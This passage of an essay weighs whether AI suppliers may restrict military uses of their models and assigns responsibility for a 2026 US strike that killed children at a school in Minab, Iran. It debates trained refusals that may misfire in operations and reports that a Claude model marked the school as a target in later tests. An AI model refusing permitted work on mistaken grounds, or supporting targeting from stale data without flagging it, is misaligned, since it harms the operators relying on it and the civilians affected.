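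A clearer difference is that OpenAI's clause on weapons, as the company published it, applied where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could loosen the limit without asking OpenAI. Hegseth would approve of that, because the decision stays with the government. But a supplier does little to meet its own responsibility by setting a limit that the buyer can remove. OpenAI's safety software might do more, if it can block requests and the company is willing to let it.

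Microsoft went further in one respect by withdrawing a service already in use. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and found support for parts of the report. In September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services but continued other work for the Israeli defence ministry.

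The Guardian also reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. Microsoft therefore ended its own part in the surveillance but probably did not stop it. Enforcement also depends heavily on what a supplier can see. Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists even though it ran the service, and Anthropic can see far less of what happens on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Microsoft's terms protect civilians in any country, but Anthropic's surveillance limit protects only Americans, and Anthropic's policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. A company may have a special duty not to help weaken its own democracy, and all states spy abroad. But false alarms would harm innocent people in Lahore as well as in Ohio, and people in Lahore can't vote out the officials responsible.

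### Is a limit a veto?

A usage policy stops the government from doing something with one company's model, whereas a veto would stop it from doing that thing at all. The Pentagon could still turn to another supplier or build its own system, and Hegseth said it had many other vendors. If he was right, Anthropic had no veto, but its refusal came closer to one if no other model was good enough.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a vendor becoming essential to a mission and then keeping control over lawful uses. But if Anthropic may refuse to sell Claude at all, it is hard to see why it may not offer Claude for only some uses and let the Pentagon decline. The buyer has a legitimate complaint when a limit is vague or is added after the military has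 come to depend on the product. Anthropic's two limits were in its terms from the start, though "mass surveillance" could have been clearer.

A limit in a contract is also easier to defend than a trained refusal. If a general breaks a contract in an emergency, lawyers can argue about it afterwards. A trained refusal takes effect at once, even if the model has misunderstood the request. The D.C. Circuit's fear that a system will fail at the critical moment is reasonable for trained refusals. A developer that trains refusals into a military model should tell the buyer what the model will refuse and let the buyer test it. However, a contract protects nobody if the buyer breaks it in secret.

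### Private rules for public force

If the three companies with the best models all adopted the same limit, it would work much like a law, although no voter had approved it. Anthropic's supporters may like its limits, but a company with factories in China might forbid the use of its model in defending Taiwan. Anyone who argues that suppliers may set whatever terms they like has to accept that limit too.

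A company has special knowledge of what its product can safely do, but not of policy questions such as whom a country defends. A lift manufacturer that sets a limit of eight passengers isn't governing the building, because it knows what the cable can bear. A developer that calls its model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is making the same kind of claim, which others can check. Of Anthropic's two limits, the one on autonomous weapons is therefore easier to justify. The objection to rule by private companies has more force against the surveillance limit, which rests partly on a view about what the law ought to be.

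That objection doesn't show that the company must help, because someone who thinks a programme is wrong may decline to work on it even if a majority voted for it. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, looks for legal support in *303 Creative*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a web designer to create wedding sites that conflicted with her beliefs. If training a model counts as expression, a similar argument might protect a developer from an order to remove the model's refusals, though it wouldn't entitle the developer to a contract.

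### Should legislatures decide?

The Cato Institute (2026), writing about a separate dispute over two Anthropic models in June, argued that Congress should pass a framework for AI because powerful actors under few effective constraints now shape the rules. For surveillance, this is the most attractive answer, because a legislature can hear from the agencies, the companies and the people being watched, and its rules would bind every supplier, including any that replaces one that refuses. Companies can also change their policies, as Google did, which is a good reason not to leave this protection to them.

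Supporters of an all-lawful-uses clause can argue that it already respects this principle, since legislatures make the laws. But the clause commits the supplier to allowing whatever the law later permits, as government lawyers interpret it, often in secret. It also lets the agency decide on uses the law doesn't address. American agencies, for example, consider it lawful to buy location data, although Congress has never openly approved profiling on the scale that AI allows.

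Until a legislature acts, the supplier has to decide whether to set limits, because selling without them is also a choice. Even a good law would leave the developer with duties. If Congress permitted autonomous weapons that met a certain standard of reliability, the developer would still have to say truthfully whether its model met that standard, and legal permission would not excuse supplying a model it knew fell short.

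### The use that neither limit covers

Critics of military AI argue instead that Anthropic set the wrong limits. Neither Lavender nor the targeting software in the bakery case would count as fully autonomous, because a person approved each target. The government could obey both limits and still use Claude to help choose thousands of targets that nobody had time to check.

The company's own argument about reliability makes this hard to dismiss. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 nominated targets were wrong. If the software attacked on its own, it would attack all 100. Requiring human approval would prevent 90 of those wrongful attacks if reviewers caught 90 percent of the errors. If hurried reviewers caught only 20 percent, it would prevent 20 and let 80 go ahead. So a model that is too unreliable to attack without approval is nearly as unsafe when hurried reviewers approve its targets.

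Anthropic could answer that the Pentagon decides how long its officers take, and that by setting the pace of a war, a supplier would take on the operational role Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting. This is a fair point. A supplier can easily state limits on kinds of use without interfering in operations, but those limits miss most of the danger. Limits that addressed that danger would have to cover staffing and speed, which are the government's to decide.

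A contract could still give the supplier some control over how its model is used without giving it a say over any target. It could require the Pentagon to test the software together with its human reviewers, at the pace it expects in war, and to tell the supplier what share of the mistakes planted in the test the reviewers caught. The Pentagon could keep the images, targets and unit names secret. If the reviewers caught 20 percent, Anthropic would know that human approval was not making up for the model's errors, and it could refuse to supply the next version for targeting until the figure improved.

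## Who was responsible for the strike on the Minab school?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon's reviewers had failed to catch the wrong target. It is the best-documented strike in which AI may have played a part, although the Pentagon has kept its own report secret.

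### What happened that morning

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016 and that a clinic next door got its own wall in 2022 or 2023 (Brumfiel 2026, NPR). The school also had a website and had been visible online for years (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

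That Saturday was a school day. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 and phoned parents to fetch their children. One father who came for his son offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later. According to Airwars (2026), a teacher who survived said the first missile hit at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later.

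There is strong evidence that American forces carried out the strike. Analysis of videos, photographs and satellite images found that at least one American Tomahawk missile had hit the cluster of buildings. Reuters' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that an initial internal military investigation found that American forces were likely responsible. The United States has said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, but by June it had not formally accepted blame. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no American official has offered evidence of this. In June he said, "I don't think it was us."

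The death toll is still uncertain. Iranian state media put it at 168. In April the local prosecutor lowered it to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Survivors described two, as did officials who spoke to Bloomberg, while an Iranian education ministry spokesman said there were three attacks.

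### How a school stayed on the target list

Officials gave Bloomberg the fullest account of the mistake when they described the Pentagon's unreleased review. The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times summarise that account.

By this account, American intelligence databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown changes there for almost a decade, and the walls, separate entrances, playground and sports markings had been visible for years before the attack. An analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. An official went further, telling the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. If so, the American government had correctly identified the school about seven years before the strike, but the people choosing targets didn't see that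 record.

The administration had ordered an overwhelming opening attack, and negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before it began. Staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets, which would normally have taken much longer. Maven helped them combine the intelligence and rank the targets.

Intelligence officers, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all helped review the list, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

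The many reviewers could all miss a playground because their checks were not independent. If five people each had a separate 80 percent chance of catching a wrong target, only about one wrong target in 3,000 would get past all five. But if all five trust the same database entry, they may do no better than one person. More time might not have helped, since they saw no reason to doubt the entry. A rule requiring someone to look at a current image, or search online for what stands at the address, would probably have helped more.

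These officials spoke anonymously, and some may have wanted to blame the staff cuts or the software rather than their own offices. Other reporting supports parts of their account. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites sources who told CNN in March that Central Command had built the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The claims that staff relied on Maven to catch stale data and that the civilian-harm team never saw the file depend more heavily on Bloomberg's sources.

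No published report shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. The wrong label predated the software's role in this war, and planners could have put the site on a list without any AI. The software could still have contributed by ranking the site high enough for a strike on the first morning. A lower rank might have left time for somebody to notice the school. No published account gives the site's rank.

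### The UN finding and the American response

In September 2026 the UN's independent fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 civilians. The mission called for full compensation and independent investigations of all parties, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

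Under the law of war, an attack is "indiscriminate" if it is not directed at a specific military objective, however precise the missile. The mission found that the United States had aimed at the school building itself, which was clearly identifiable as civilian, and found no evidence of any military use. It considered the failure to update the database and confirm the target reckless, not merely negligent, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting something civilian.

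It is less clear who had that knowledge. The 2019 analyst knew, or half knew, about this building but didn't choose targets. The people who approved it seem to have been confident that it was military. Combining what different people knew may be a fair way to judge a state, but it doesn't show that any one of them was reckless. The finding fits individuals better if the relevant knowledge was of the general risk. Somebody who knew that the databases were old and still sent 1,000 targets through them in a few days accepted a serious risk, even without knowing about this school. That may not be enough for a criminal conviction, since some courts require more than recklessness.

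The mission isn't a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof at a trial. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside report and said its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Her reply doesn't address the evidence about the school. The mission also doesn't seem biased toward the Iranian government, since its report accuses that government of crimes against humanity, including murder and torture, in its crackdown on protesters.

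Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school, not AI. Iran left a school beside a naval base, and its state media announced school closures only at 10:15, about half an hour after the first reports of bombing. A government that expects war should move children away from its bases. But Iran's failure to do so would excuse the Americans much more if they had aimed at the base and missed. If they aimed at the school, its location mattered mainly because it had helped the wrong label persist.

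### The political leaders

President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth controlled when the war began, how large the opening attack was and how many people worked on protecting civilians. Hegseth had cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office the Pentagon created in late 2022 at the direction of Congress. Wes Bryant, who led its work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office from updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

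Nothing published suggests that either man knew about the school. They should have known the general risk, because Bryant says it was well known in the Pentagon that the no-strike list was out of date. The United States had also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after databases listed it at an old address.

Hegseth inherited a known weakness and cut the staff whose job was to fix it, and the government then started a war at a pace that made those staff more necessary. The government bears considerable responsibility for that combination, even if it did not cause the original mistake. But a former Pentagon official went a little too far in describing the strike as a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The label had been wrong for years under several defense secretaries, the list was already out of date when Bryant worked there, and nobody can be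 sure that a full team would have got to Minab in time.

Time pressure is also a poor excuse, because the United States and Israel chose the day of the attack. The need for surprise may have been a good reason to hit ships and missile launchers at once, but it is a weaker reason to include every building on an old list. We don't know whether anyone told the leaders that the staff needed more time. If officers warned the leaders and they refused to wait, the leaders are much more to blame than if every office reported that it was ready.

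Their duty to account for the strike doesn't depend on the answer. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. In June, Hegseth said the Minab report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that by October officials said the investigation had been almost complete for several months. It also reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. By early December it did not appear to be public. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee the report within 30 days of completion, but that would do little while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing.

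### The commanders

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helped his staff process information quickly while humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. He meant to reassure people, but his statement also makes his command responsible for the review. Commanders could decide which targets needed a second look, which could wait, and whether anyone from the civilian-harm team had to see a file before approval.

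They could see that this last check could not work without knowing anything about Minab. At ten minutes per target and ten hours a day, the one remaining specialist could review 60 targets a day, so 1,000 would take more than two weeks. There were only a few days, so most of the list had to go without that review. A commander could have sent the specialist the buildings nearest to homes, or put off strikes on fixed sites that nobody had checked recently.

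The public doesn't know which officer approved the school as a target, what that officer saw, or whether Central Command resisted the cut from ten people to one. The officer may deserve little blame if the file gave a recent date for a check that nobody had made, but was careless if the file showed that nobody had looked at the building for ten years. Whoever designed the review has less of an excuse, because not knowing about one building doesn't explain approving a process with no way to discover such mistakes.

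### The database owners

The Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly supplied the outdated record, so it had more control than anyone else over the original error and could have corrected it at any time after the wall went up. According to The New York Times (2026), Iran's navy had not been one of the agency's top priorities because the agency concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

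That explains the neglect and partly excuses it. There are thousands of possible targets in Iran, as an expert told Brumfiel a few days after the strike, and no agency can watch them all every day, but it can check them occasionally. Spending ten minutes comparing each of 5,000 entries with a current image would take about 830 hours, or one working week for 21 people. If that was too much, the agency could have marked the entries that nobody had checked for three years and let the commanders decide whether to trust them.

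The analyst who made the note in 2019 seems to have done better than most of the people involved. We don't know whether the analyst also warned somebody or whether anyone read the note. Bloomberg's sources say that the analyst recorded changes to the site. A busy colleague might reasonably have left such a note for later, but a clear statement that the building was now a school would have needed a correction the same week. The officials who ran two unconnected systems, with no procedure for passing corrections between them, are more to blame than the analyst, who entered the correction into one of them.

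### The targeting staff

The targeting staff could have identified the school with ordinary tools. It had murals, a playground and a website. Military Times reports that it was fewer than 100 yards from the naval installation, so anyone planning an attack on the base should have asked what the neighbouring buildings were. The staff also had a duty to verify the target, and an old label doesn't remove that duty.

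Blaming them individually is harder, because nobody has published how long they had for this target or which images they opened. If an imagery specialist saw a current picture showing a playground and cleared the site as a target anyway, that was a serious failure. The reported use of dated imagery makes it more likely that the specialist saw an old picture, in which case whoever supplied it is partly at fault.

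How far the staff's reported faith in Maven was justified also depends on where it came from. An officer who had heard in training that the software flags old intelligence was entitled to rely on that to some extent, but one who assumed it because the software seemed clever should have asked. With 1,000 targets to get through, each group could easily believe that another had checked the age of the data. The staff left the check to Maven, and Palantir says Maven was not meant to do it.

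### Palantir

According to Hindustan Times, Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the data fed into Maven or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. The first claim is largely convincing, because the government collected the intelligence, labelled the site and failed to correct the label, and Palantir presumably had no authority to change the record.

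The second part, about identifying deficiencies, is harder to accept without seeing the contract. Palantir controlled much of how Maven presented evidence, such as whether an officer could see the date of the last check or a conflict between a label and a photograph. A company whose product combines intelligence from many sources must know that some of it will be out of date. A Palantir spokesperson has elsewhere called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians, which is hard to reconcile with the view that finding bad intelligence is entirely someone else's job.

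A source told Bloomberg that after the strike Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. Building these tools isn't in itself an admission of fault, just as a landlord who adds a handrail after a tenant falls hasn't admitted that the stairs were dangerous. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove carelessness, partly because owners would then be slower to make them. Courts may allow such evidence to show that a repair was possible if the owner denies that it was.

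Palantir built the new tools within months, so it could probably have built something like them before the war. That doesn't establish that it should have, since the Pentagon could have asked for them too. Whether Palantir had a duty to act before the war depends on whether it knew, or could easily have learned, that officers relied on Maven to catch stale data. If it knew, it had to provide the check or tell them plainly that there wasn't one. A warning would have taken almost no effort, so this duty is much easier to defend than a duty to build the tools in advance. If officers assumed on their own that Maven caught stale data and never mentioned it to the company, the new tools are simply an improvement.

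It is unclear whether the tools would have saved the school. They couldn't have found the 2019 note if Maven had no access to the system that held it, but they might have detected a playground at the supposed military building. Palantir and the Pentagon could test this by running the tools on the file exactly as it stood on 27 February.

### Anthropic

Claude's role is the least certain. Military Times reports that Claude, inside Maven, helped rank targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school and whether a human had verified it. Officials have said investigators looked into whether AI models were to blame, but nobody has published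 evidence that Claude processed the Minab file.

If the model wrote the legal justification for the strike, it could have produced a fluent and sensible page that rested entirely on a record wrongly labeling the site a Revolutionary Guard facility. A lawyer in a hurry might have felt surer after reading it. Anthropic could have foreseen that kind of error without knowing anything about Minab. It could have trained the model to give the date of the intelligence it relied on and to say when nothing recent supported that intelligence, or at least warned the Pentagon if tests showed that the model didn't do this.

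Anthropic couldn't see the database, the operation or the Pentagon's prompts, and couldn't stop the strike. Neither of its two contractual limits covered target selection that people approved. In later tests, a newer, commercial Claude model marked the same school as a target, but this doesn't show what the Pentagon's version did in February. On the published evidence, Anthropic is responsible for supplying a model for this kind of work and for how well it tested that model, but there is no good basis for blaming it for these deaths.

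Maven's records for this target could change that assessment. They might show whether Claude handled the file, how high the software ranked the site, and what date the reviewers saw on the imagery. Such records may not exist. After the 2024 strike in al-Qaim that killed a student, the military said it could not tell whether it had used AI.
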